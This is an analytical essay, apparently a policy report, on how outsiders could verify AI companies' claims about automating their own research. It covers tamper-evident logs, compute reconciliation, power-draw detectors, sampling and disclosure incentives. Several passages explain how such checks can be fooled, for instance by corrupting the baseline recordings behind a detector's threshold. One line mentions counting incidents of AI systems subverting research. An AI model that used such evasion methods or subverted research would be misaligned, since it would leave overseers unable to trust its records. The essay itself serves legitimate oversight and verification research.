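OpenAI accepts much of this argument. It expects the overall pace of research to increase less than its figures for code, experiments and agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks. As automation advances, it writes, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and compute may limit progress more than it does now. It still says its findings are consistent with a broad impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". These staff see the work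 every day, but METR's first developer trial showed that such impressions can be very wrong.

The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally increased from January to July, although it counted only tasks whose outcome its classifier could establish. Either way, success rates are weak evidence about the pace of research. They can stay flat while agents improve if researchers hand over harder problems, and they can rise without the next model arriving any sooner if the agents succeed on tasks that weren't delaying it.

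Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research even if people still do the most important part, choosing what to work on. It says that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that progress in between is mostly incremental work of the kind Claude now does well. It adds that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people can concentrate on setting directions, which it estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person can direct far more work than before.

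By Amdahl's law, the possible speedup depends heavily on that percentage. If setting directions took 5% of the original time and agents did everything else instantly, research would move 20 times faster. But interpreting ambiguous results and deciding when to give up on an idea also require judgement. If all such work took 25% of the time, research would move at most four times faster. Anthropic also writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. This supports its claim that rare flashes of insight matter less than people think, but it also means that chips could limit progress once agents have made the remaining labour cheap. Anthropic acknowledges that energy and compute could become the binding constraint, and that human review will be a bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude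 writes it.

### The last human step

Chan and colleagues also expect compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work to limit any speed-up, though they find at least some speed-up plausible. They warn that progress may not increase linearly with automation. Automating the last human bottleneck could greatly change the pace of research while barely changing the metrics.

Suppose an agent needs an hour for each step of a project and then waits for a researcher to approve the next one. Her decision takes three minutes, but because of nights, weekends and other projects, the agent waits 15 hours on average, so it completes about ten steps a week. If the company then lets the agent approve its own steps, the agent completes 168 a week, as long as there are enough chips. The agent's share of the working time rises only from 95% to 100%, but the project moves 16 times faster.

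AI's share of the work can also rise without speeding up research much. If agents had taken over more and more of the work within each step while the researcher still approved every step, AI's share could have climbed from 50% to 95% with little change in pace, because the project would have spent most of each week waiting for her. To anticipate a sudden acceleration, a company could record how long its agents wait for people, how long they wait for chips, and how often a person's answer changes what the agent does next. If agents mostly wait for people, and people nearly always approve, the company could remove the approval step at any time, and research might suddenly speed up.

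## How could an outsider tell that the records are true?

A company takes all of these measurements on its own systems, and it may want the results to look higher or lower than they are. Outsiders can rarely inspect everything, so they need checks that would expose both overstated and understated results.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A high level of automation can attract investors, and a company that sells coding agents can use its own results as advertising. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong scores on research tests to publish them for marketing and recruiting, while companies with weak scores may publish only some or none of them.

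Companies may have a reason to understate AI's contribution to their research because of their own safety policies, as well as fear of government intervention. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. OpenAI's has a threshold for models that help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Crossing such a threshold can oblige a company to add safeguards, so a company close to one benefits from reporting low figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers might also play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their own reputations.

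A metric that is hard to inflate may still be easy to shrink. For example, the dashboard Anthropic offers its customers credits Claude with a merged line of code only if the line matches a session log. Someone would need a log containing the same code to inflate that count, but could shrink it just by losing some logs.

With most records, an outsider can check for false entries, which inflate a total, by picking some entries and asking for evidence of each. This check doesn't reveal missing entries, which make a total too low. To find those, the outsider needs a second record kept for another purpose, such as electricity readings or customers' bills.

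### How a tamper-evident log works

Suppose a company's scheduler writes an entry for every job, with the account that launched it, the number of chips, the hours and the outcome. The company can make later changes to this log detectable in four steps:

1. **Hashing.** The company computes a hash of each entry. A common method, SHA-256, turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Changing one character produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.
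2. **Chaining.** Each hash also covers the hash before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, writes this as $h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the new entry and $H$ the hash function. If someone later changes "64 chips" to "640 chips" in entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.
3. **Publishing a commitment.** At the end of each day, the company publishes the latest hash or gives it to someone outside its control. The hash commits the company to the whole log without revealing any of it.
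4. **Proving inclusion.** Months later, an outsider asks for entry 500, and the company proves that this exact entry was in the log when it published the hash.

With a simple chain, the last step would require the company to hand over much of the log. A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until it has a single hash, the root, which it publishes. To prove that entry 3 of eight is in the log, it hands over the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8. The outsider combines them and checks that the result equals the published root. For a billion entries, roughly the number of agent decisions that Anthropic analysed in August, a proof takes about 30 hashes. (The hash of entry 4 would let the outsider test guesses about that entry, so the company should add a random number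 to each entry before hashing.)

These methods are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026), another logging system for agents, traces them back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees. It protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). Its logs also support a second kind of proof, which shows that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added at the end. Investors and regulators could therefore compare the roots they had received to check that a company had shown them both the same history.

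According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), such a commitment proves that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time and that any later change would be detectable. That would be useful for Anthropic's automation index, which covers months before the company announced it. If Anthropic had published a root every month, it could now prove that nobody had edited the old records after it decided what to measure.

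The proof doesn't show whether the entry was true when the company wrote it. If a researcher launches a job and the company's software records an agent's account as the one that launched it, the chain will preserve the false entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that hash chains protect entries made before an attacker takes over the system. A company that wants to mislead outsiders, however, controls its logging from the first entry. The paper also notes that a log service is not enough when its operator is a party to the dispute.

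The proof also doesn't show that the log is complete, because a job that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can apply only to actions that pass through the logging system.

### Accounts that have to balance

A false entry is harder to maintain if it has to agree with other records. Accountants check records against each other in a process called reconciliation. An AI company's recorded chip-hours have to be consistent with the chips it has and the electricity it uses, its token counts with the compute it uses for inference, and the merged changes it attributes to agents with the records of those agents' sessions.

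Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, or 1,680,000 chip-hours a week. Its servers can generate at most 2 million tokens per chip-hour. Its agents wrote 160 billion tokens last week, but the company claims they wrote 400 billion.

| Use | Real chip-hours | Chip-hours implied by the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Experiments | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Inference for customers | 280,000 | 280,000 |
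| Inference for the company's agents | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Idle | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 1,680,000 | 1,800,000 |

The claim would require 120,000 more chip-hours than the company has. The company could subtract them from the hours it recorded for customers' inference, but then its servers could not have produced all the tokens that customers paid for. It could instead claim that no chip was ever idle, which would make the total balance exactly.

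Electricity might expose that second lie. If a busy chip draws 700 watts and an idle one 100, the company really used 1,104 megawatt-hours, while the false accounts imply 1,176. The difference is only 6.5%, and a busy chip's power draw can easily vary by more than that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied the related problem of how much hidden work a chip could do without drawing a suspicious amount of power. They found that electricity readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden work, because the energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. The limit becomes much tighter if the outsider can re-run the operator's declared work.

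*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests measuring chip-hours with an electricity meter on each server's power unit, and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. An outsider could then see which servers had been idle, instead of inferring it from the electricity bill for the whole building.

Reconciliation can also catch a company that understates its automation. If the company records 60,000 of its own agents' 80,000 chip-hours as customer use, the total still balances, but the reported customer inference is 21% more than its customers' bills can account for.

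It doesn't catch everything. If people launched 400,000 of the 500,000 chip-hours of experiments and the company credited half of that 400,000 to agents, the table would stay the same. Only the session logs could show the false credit, because the company would have no sessions in which an agent launched those jobs.

A determined company could forge the sessions. Suppose it says that agents wrote 9,000 of the 10,000 changes it merged in a month, but only 6,000 of those 9,000 match a session. If it invents 3,000 more sessions of 500,000 tokens each, it adds 1.5 billion tokens to its accounts. That is less than 1% of what its agents actually wrote in a week, so the total would barely change. Reconciliation works best against large false claims about work that uses a lot of compute.

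An honest company's declared computation may also differ from what its chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of recomputation, in which chips repeat some operations during training to save memory. A company might declare a training run of $10^{25}$ operations when its chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. If an outsider accepts such gaps without an explanation, a company could hide work half as large as the declared run.

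*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a company could prove that it had not carried out a forbidden training run, by having every workload verified and showing that the workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Proving that agents had launched no more than a certain share of experiments would require a similarly complete account, with a verified label on every job.

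Readers can check a company's published figures against each other only if it publishes enough of them. They can't find a mistake in the three percentages that OpenAI published about its Astra restrictions, because any three percentages of this kind fit some division of the chips. If OpenAI had also published a fourth figure, such as that Astra had 40% of the chips before the restrictions, readers would have seen a contradiction, because the increase for other models would then have offset only 44% of Astra's loss, not the reported 85%.

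### Evidence from the chips themselves

Much of the research on verifying how companies use their chips builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs. At random moments, chips would copy the part of the model in their memory and record a hash of the copy. The company would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check whether the training described in the transcript could have produced the recorded copies. If the company could predict the moments, it could swap in a different model just before each recording. Governments would also track chip sales, so that companies couldn't train models on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

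Smaller training runs take far more inspections to catch. Shavit calculated that if a company has 100,000 H100 chips, inspectors would need to check about 770 of them a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of about $10^{25}$ operations. For a run the size of GPT-3, about 30 times smaller, they would need to check about 24,000. The method is much better suited to large training runs than to the small experiments that make up most of the total count. Shavit presented it as a high-level design with open problems, and later researchers have mostly tested individual parts of such schemes.

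Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single H200 chip from outside. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for models that their classifier had not seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A version of the detector hardened against disguises still caught the training at least 99% of the time for three of the four, without having seen that disguise before.

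*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that doesn't need examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded the current of an H200 GPU while it was idle or running a trained model, and fitted a detector to those recordings alone, so that anything that looked different would set off an alarm. The test included 188 episodes of training, lasting five seconds to four minutes, hidden in periods when the chip was supposed to be only running a trained model. The detector found all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours without hidden training.

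However, the operator can corrupt the recordings that define honest work. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recordings that set the alarm threshold were about 28 minutes long. Adding a minute and a half of training to them made the detector miss all the training in one run where training and inference shared the chip. The detector raised no extra alarms on honest work, so the outsider would have had no warning. It still caught obvious training, so running some as a test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Kimpson used only one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers the power meter of an entire data centre, but tests its method on modelled power traces rather than measurements.

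Other methods check what a model wrote. Language models choose their words partly at random, but the same model with the same random seed will make nearly the same choices. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to compare logged output with a trusted copy of the model, and could detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, whether a provider had substituted a compressed version. An outsider could use such a test to confirm that the tokens in a usage log came from the model the company named. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that some other replay methods prove less, because a provider could write any text it liked and compute matching fingerprints afterwards. Even a perfect replay would not show that anyone had needed the text.

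To check that the records are complete, an outsider needs a record that the company doesn't keep. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. If researchers' requests to agents come from outside the building, and the company later left some of them out of its usage log, the log would not match the hashes. The device wouldn't record the activity of an agent that ran entirely within the data centre.

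These methods could show that a chip was training a model, or that a particular model wrote a particular text, but none of them shows whether an agent or a person decided to launch a job. Someone has to read the records to check that label.

### Drawing a random sample

Nobody can read every record, but a random sample goes a long way. If a share $q$ of the labels is wrong and an outsider checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

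$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in 60 checks is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 45%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 checks. The total number of labels hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 60 checks are about as informative for a million merged changes as for ten thousand.

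Finding an error is easier than estimating how many there are. If three of 60 sampled labels are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Some errors are honest, and the direction of the errors can help show whether they are. If mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower the company's figure, ten mistakes would all favour the company only about once in a thousand samples.

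The formula works only if the company can't influence the sample. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong. If the company chooses the 60 records, it can choose them all from the 80,000 correct ones. If the outsider chooses them but the company can still edit the log, the company only has to correct the dozen or so wrong labels in the sample. The company should therefore publish a commitment to the whole log before the outsider draws the sample, then hand over the chosen records with proofs that they were in the log. The evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed could act as the outsider, since Ghaffary reports that their access to internal data will be comparable to employees' access.

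To check a label, the outsider has to compare it with other evidence. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model read each transcript and classify the work, then compared the classifications with automatically recorded telemetry, such as whether any lines of code had changed. A session classified as fixing code, but in which no code changed, would need a closer look. For an AI-run experiment, the outsider would read the agent's session to see whether the agent chose the settings or only started the run.

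Samples can also miss the records that matter most. The team described earlier ran 191 jobs, one of which used 70% of the compute. If the outsider draws 60 of the jobs with equal probability, the sample has only a 31% chance of including the large one. The outsider would do better to pick a random chip and a random minute, and ask what that chip was running at that time. Each draw would have a 70% chance of selecting the large job if the chips were never idle.

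This method can also find missing entries. If a chip was using full power at 3:12 on Tuesday morning and the log has no job for it, the company needs to explain why. If 5% of busy chip-time is missing from the log, 60 draws from busy chip-time again have about a 95% chance of finding a gap. However, the outsider needs a complete list of chips, and the list may leave out machines the company rents from someone else.

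An evaluator inside a company could also test whether the log is complete by launching some ordinary-looking jobs through agents and checking whether all of them appear in it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a similar method, in which an auditor behaves like an ordinary user and sends random queries to an AI provider to check that the provider runs the model it claims to run. If the company could recognise the evaluator's jobs, it could log those and still leave out others.

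### True figures, selectively published

A company can pass all these tests and still give a misleading picture, because the tests apply only to the records and figures it includes. OpenAI says that its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents. Its charts of success rates leave out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Both rules are reasonable ways to reduce noise, but they can change the result. If agents succeed in 60 of 100 sessions, fail in 20, and the outcome of the other 20 is uncertain, the published rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

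Anthropic's count of running agents covers only one platform, so it would rise if a team moved its agents to that platform from another. A company could also leave out a whole team, for instance by moving its most automated work into a subsidiary.

A company can also choose among several true figures. Anthropic's June essay gave two figures for the share of code written by AI, with an explanation. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, used the lower one, while The Decoder chose the higher. A company that preferred one figure could have left out the other.

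Toner and colleagues wrote that access to empirical information about the automation of AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR (2026) wrote in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it could have used only the evidence in the report. It recommended that Anthropic improve its surveys and also publish other kinds of evidence.

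The sampling formula also shows how much a company can influence the impression it gives by choosing which metrics to report. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent metrics, and each has a 5% chance of an impressive jump in any quarter from noise alone. The chance that at least one will jump is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A company that picks its headline figure after seeing all 20 will therefore have an impressive jump to report in most quarters, even if nothing has changed. It could also select large falls to make itself look less automated.

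Choosing the period has a similar effect. Suppose agents launch 25% of a company's experimental compute on average, and the share varies from week to week with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the variation is roughly normal, the highest weekly share in a 13-week quarter will average about 33%, and the lowest about 17%. A company could present either week as a "sample week". Anthropic's compute figures come from one week in July. Nothing in the press coverage suggests that Anthropic picked the week for its result, but readers can't rule that out.

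A company can give up this freedom by fixing its definitions and schedule before it sees the data. For example, it could publish the following plan in December for the coming year:

- The metric is the share of experimental chip-hours in jobs that an agent submitted without a person approving the settings.
- The total includes every team and all rented chips, and jobs with no known origin appear as a separate category.
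- After each quarter, an outsider draws one week at random, and the company publishes the figure for that week within 30 days.
- If the company changes the definition, it publishes both the old and the new figure for at least two quarters.

Under this plan, the company can't choose the best week or prepare for the chosen one, because nobody knows in advance which week it will be. The last rule matters because some changes will be necessary. OpenAI expects to change its approach as its measurement techniques improve, and a definition that suits today's agents may not suit those in use two years from now. Reporting figures under both the old and new definitions for a while lets readers see how much of a rise comes from the new definition.

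A plan also helps readers notice omissions, because if a company promises ten figures and publishes nine, they can ask why one is missing. Anthropic intends to publish its metrics regularly, which is a step toward such a plan, but this doesn't commit it to particular definitions. The company could also have tried several definitions privately and kept the most flattering one. To prevent that, someone else would have to choose the definition, or several companies would have to agree on one.

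### From the hardest record to falsify to the easiest

If an outsider can use commitments, reconciliation and random samples, the four kinds of record differ considerably in how much work it would take to inflate them undetected.

| Rank | Record | What a false figure has to agree with | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hardest) | Compute spent on AI-run experiments | Chips, electricity, customers' bills, agent sessions | The label that says who launched a job |
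| 2 | Merged code | Code history, reviews, agent sessions | The label that says who wrote a line |
| 3 | Agent use | Inference compute | Real but useless activity |
| 4 (easiest) | Number of experiments | Almost nothing | Tiny runs |

Compute comes first because the total has a physical limit, so any chip-hours falsely added to one use must be taken from another. The label is much weaker evidence than the total, as the example of the experiments showed. But a few large jobs usually account for much of the compute, so a company would have to mislabel some of them to change the share substantially. An outsider who checks random chips at random minutes is most likely to find those large jobs.

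Merged code is hard to fake. Git, the system in which most companies keep their code, chains commits with hashes, and many engineers have copies of the history. Invented code would also have to work with the rest of the product. Authorship is easier to fake. A company could have an agent retype code that people had already written, just before merging it, and the session logs would match the merged code. But many engineers would have to take part to noticeably change the share of code credited to AI, and any of them could reveal it.

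Records of agent use rank lower because they are easy to inflate. A company can invent a modest number of sessions without creating a noticeable mismatch with its inference accounts, or it can run agents on pointless tasks and log them truthfully. The pointless sessions would pass a replay test, because the model really did write every token.

The number of experiments is the easiest record to falsify. If the company with 10,000 chips invented 10,000 one-minute runs on one chip each, they would add up to 167 chip-hours, or 0.01% of its weekly total, which is too little to show up on an electricity meter or in a compute account. An outsider might catch the invented runs by sampling the log and asking to see the results, but the company could avoid that risk by actually running 10,000 trivial experiments.

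The order of difficulty changes slightly for a company that wants to look less automated. Hiding agent use is harder than hiding AI-written code, because the company must still explain what the chips that ran the agents were doing. To hide AI-written code, an engineer can remove a label or delete a session log without changing the code. The number of experiments is still the easiest to change, since the company can pack hundreds of runs into one job.

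## What would rivals learn from the published figures?

Checks on a company's records work better the more the company reveals, but rivals can also read whatever it publishes. Suppose a company finds, after months of trial and error, that agents run small experiments well but waste compute on large ones. If it publishes how its agents' compute divides between the two, a rival can organise its own research the same way without repeating those months of work. The advantage the company loses is a proprietary cost, and it gives even an honest company a reason to keep its records private.

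### Verrecchia's model

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analysed how such a cost affects voluntary disclosure. In a simple version of his model, each company has a value between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and only the company knows its own. It can publish the value truthfully at a cost $c$ or stay silent. Investors price a company that publishes its value at that value minus $c$, and every silent company at the average value of all silent companies.

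If all companies below some threshold $t$ stay silent, their average value is $t/2$. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad t = 2c.$$

With a cost of 0.2, only companies above 0.4 publish. Any company that stays silent gets 0.2, so a company at 0.7 publishes and gets 0.5, while a company at 0.3 stays silent because publishing would get it only 0.1. Every company publishes if there is no cost, as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument about hard evidence, and none does if the cost is 0.5 or more. A fairly small cost can therefore keep many companies silent, and outsiders can infer only that those companies are below the threshold.

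Several of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly:

- The cost is the same for every company. A highly automated AI company probably has more to lose, because its figures say more about methods worth copying. If publishing cost a company at 0.9 as much as 0.8, it would get only 0.1 and would rather stay silent among the weaker companies.
- Investors know that the company has the figure. Toner and colleagues point out that AI companies often lack incentives to spend much on collecting such information, so a silent company may never have counted.
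- A higher value is always better. A high level of automation may please investors and alarm regulators.
- Published values are true. Most of what AI companies publish about their research is closer to cheap talk.

Publishing harms some companies more than others, and this matters most when interpreting a company's silence. In the simple model, silence suggests that the company's figure is low. But among AI companies, the most automated one could have the strongest reason to publish nothing.

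### What each record gives away

Compute records would probably reveal the most. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it shows both a company's resources relative to its competitors' and the productivity of its research. They note that many leading companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Toner and colleagues suggest that a division between experiments designed by people and experiments designed by AI could also show how far a company's leaders trust their agents' research taste.

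Frequent compute figures could also reveal when the next model is due. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He says a training run of $10^{27}$ operations, which would have continued the trend of earlier GPT models, would have needed at least 200,000 of them. Such a run would have lasted about three months. A weekly breakdown of compute would have shown the share for pre-training jump by at least 40 percentage points and stay there. A rival who saw the jump in March could have prepared for a new model in the second half of the year.

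A rival would learn much less from the total number of experiments, unless the company broke it down by topic. If experiments on long-term memory rose from 2% to 20% of the total in one quarter, a rival might guess that an early result had looked promising. A rival could also divide the company's total compute by the number of experiments to find their average size. If the company used 9 million chip-hours for 30,000 experiments, the average would be 300 chip-hours, and a rival whose average was 1,000 might wonder whether its own experiments were larger than necessary.

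Records of agent use mainly show which tasks agents handle well and how researchers work with them. OpenAI's success rates for tasks of different lengths can help anyone decide what to delegate. Fortune observed that OpenAI's heaviest users spend more than ten times as much on agents as the typical researcher, and that most researchers use agents sparingly and hesitantly. From this gap, a rival could conclude that teaching its staff to manage many agents would help more than waiting for a better model.

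A rival can also combine usage figures with information from other sources. OpenAI's August figures imply average use of at least $940 per researcher per day. Chan and colleagues mention LinkedIn as a public source on headcount and hiring trends. If a rival counted 1,000 OpenAI researchers there (a number invented for this example), it could estimate that OpenAI's agents used at least $940,000 of inference a day at list prices.

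Rivals would learn the least from the share of merged code written by AI. It shows that engineers at the company have adopted agents, which rivals could guess from their own engineers' behaviour. The figure would be more sensitive if the company broke it down by project.

| Record | What a rival could learn | Likely sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on AI-run experiments | Scale of resources, priorities, trust in agents, timing of large runs | High |
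| Number of experiments | Priorities, if sorted by topic; typical size, if combined with compute | Moderate if sorted, low as a total |
| Agent use | Which tasks agents handle well, how staff use them, spending on inference | Low to moderate |
| Merged code | How widely engineers have adopted agents | Low |

The rating for compute is the one Chan and colleagues give to the whole distribution of compute. They didn't rate the other three records, so those ratings are inferred from what they wrote about similar metrics and from what companies already publish. For example, they rate a breakdown of researchers' time as low to moderate, because it shows which work AI is successfully automating, and a detailed version could expose strategic priorities or weaknesses.

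Chan and colleagues rate the capital share of research spending as moderately sensitive. It reveals the basic structure of a company's spending but doesn't directly expose its techniques or what its models can do. A company with a capital share of 80% could be spending $100 million or $10 billion on research. They rate headcount and staff performance higher, at moderate to high, partly because staff objectives could reveal research strategies.

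Their ratings also cover harms other than proprietary cost. Publishing salaries could invite public criticism, time-tracking software could invade employees' privacy, and a count of incidents in which AI systems subverted research could undermine confidence in the company's products. These harms can occur even if rivals gain nothing. When a company refuses to publish a figure because it is sensitive, it helps to ask whether competitors could use the figure or whether it would merely be embarrassing.

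Compute is the hardest of the four records to falsify because the total has to agree with a company's chips, electricity and customers' bills. That also makes it the most revealing, since a rival can work backwards from the total to learn about all three. Outsiders would do better to ask for AI's share of merged code. Merged code is also fairly hard to invent, and a company reveals little by publishing the share and letting an auditor check the labels.

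### The division behind OpenAI's percentages

A company that publishes only percentages may still reveal a breakdown it hasn't stated. For example, OpenAI reported that when it restricted its Astra models in August 2026, their number of chips fell by 59.2%, that of other models rose by 17.2%, and the rise offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI's text doesn't include the original split, but these three numbers imply that Astra had roughly a quarter of the chips. Even if "about 85%" means anywhere from 80% to 90%, Astra's share must have been between 24% and 27%.

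Without the 85% figure, rivals could still have roughly estimated the division, because OpenAI also wrote that the total was "largely unchanged". If that means the total moved by no more than 5% in either direction, they could have calculated from the two remaining percentages that Astra's share was between 16% and 29%.

Once a rival has worked out how the chips are divided, it can update that division using later percentages. After the restrictions, Astra had about 11% of the allocation. Suppose OpenAI announced some weeks later that the number of chips allocated to Astra had doubled and the number allocated to other models had fallen by 5%. A rival could then calculate that Astra's share had risen to about 20%, although OpenAI had not stated a share in either announcement.

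Publishing these figures probably did OpenAI little harm. They cover only the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed, so they don't show how it divides all its compute. The restrictions of 20 July had already cut into this work before the 59.2% fall, so a quarter is unlikely to be Astra's usual share. OpenAI published the figures on 6 September, three days after it released Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, so rivals couldn't use them to anticipate the release.

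The Next Web called the chart of this reallocation the most useful thing in the two posts OpenAI published that day, because it showed what a safety restriction achieves in a company that wanted it to work. A stricter rule about protecting compute data might have kept the chart from the public.

### What publicity brings in and what rivals already know

Chan and colleagues expect companies to share favourable staff surveys to help with marketing and recruiting, and leading companies to publish gains in compute efficiency for the same reasons. In Verrecchia's model, such benefits reduce the net cost of publishing. If publishing costs 0.2 but brings in sales and recruits worth 0.15, the net cost is 0.05, and only companies below 0.1 withhold their figures. If the benefit exceeds the cost, all companies publish.

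High figures are good advertising, which may explain why the public knows a good deal about how many tokens and lines of code agents produce at OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less about the compute that agents direct. Publishing other results could hurt a company. Chan and colleagues note that a study in which people working with AI did far better than AI alone could undermine a company's claims about its agents, while one in which AI alone did better could raise public fears about jobs and control.

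Publishing a figure also costs nothing if rivals already have it, and they have several sources:

- **Suppliers.** Anthropic signed a deal in October 2025 to use up to one million of Google's TPU chips, as Lee (2025), in *Google and Anthropic approach LLMs differently*, reports. Google makes competing models, so one of Anthropic's main rivals knows a lot about its supply of chips.
- **Former staff.** People who change employers know which methods worked, which is usually worth more than a percentage. Some also comment in public. Transformer cites remarks on the future of pre-training by OpenAI's former chief research officer and by another former researcher there.
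- **Leaks and outside estimates.** According to leaked data that Transformer cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. That is 54 to 60 million chip-hours. Another estimate it cites put the share of OpenAI's compute used for inference at 44%.

These sources reveal much more about a company's total resources than about how it uses them. Google can count the chips it supplies to Anthropic, but not how many of Anthropic's experiments were launched by agents, and a former employee's knowledge becomes outdated within months. Publishing recent and detailed breakdowns therefore does the most competitive harm, though the harm depends on the rival. A start-up might learn something from a total that Google could already estimate.

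Disclosure could also harm people outside the company. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the company's redactions to METR's November report partly by saying that the details were commercially sensitive. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he added that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. An independent reviewer should weigh this reason separately, because it could justify secrecy about methods even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in them. It is a weaker reason for withholding a total that doesn't reveal how to achieve it.

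### Ways to publish less

A company can lower the proprietary cost without staying silent, but each way of doing so makes its claims harder to check.

| Form of disclosure | What it hides from rivals | What outsiders can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios | Totals | Whether the figures fit the company's chips and electricity |
| Ranges | Exact levels and small changes | Errors that stay within the range |
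| Delay | Current projects and plans | The present situation |
| Industry totals | Each company's figures | Any single company's report |
| Confidential reports to government | Everything, if the government keeps them secret | The figures themselves |
| Proof of crossing a threshold | How far the figure is above or below it | Whether the underlying labels are true |

Anthropic's September figures are mostly ratios. For example, Mint reports that safety work used about 6% of research compute in the sample week, but doesn't give the total. A reader therefore can't check the percentage against an electricity bill, and it could look just as plausible if the company had left out half of its data centres.

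Auditors can verify a range with fewer records than an exact figure would require. Suppose agents launched 30% of a company's experiments. A random sample of 100 records would typically put the share between 21% and 39%, which is enough to support a published range of 20% to 40% but not a claim of exactly 30%. However, a rise from 21% to 39% would go unnoticed, while a rise from 39% to 41% would move the company into a new range. A company near a boundary would also have a strong reason to relabel a few jobs.

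Delaying publication works best for information about schedules, which loses its value to rivals once the model is out. But automation may change faster than the public learns about it. With a six-month delay, readers of Anthropic's index in August would have seen February's figure of less than 1% instead of 26%. The company could at least publish a hash of its records immediately, so that outsiders could later confirm that it hadn't changed them.

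An industry total hides each company's figure only if enough companies contribute to it. If two companies report 100 million chip-hours between them and one used 60 million, it knows that the other used 40 million. Even with more companies, a total can reveal roughly how much the largest used. Suppose five companies report a total of 1,000 units, of which the largest used 700 and the second largest 200. The second largest can subtract its own 200 and conclude that the largest used at most 800, which is within 15% of the truth. Statistical offices often withhold totals for this reason when there are few contributors or one of them dominates.

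Totals and averages can also hide what outsiders most want to know. If five companies are the same size, and agents direct 80% of the experiments at one and 10% at each of the others, the industry average is 24%. That average wouldn't reveal that one company had nearly automated its experiments. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a related plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. A written assessment can at least show that one company is unlike the rest, even without naming that company.

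Someone who sees the confidential evidence can find errors that the public can't. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it found that the company's summary of its staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which readers of the summary had no way to notice. But the public has to trust the reviewer's account of everything that remains secret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the public evidence under a separate heading, which helps readers see what they could check themselves.

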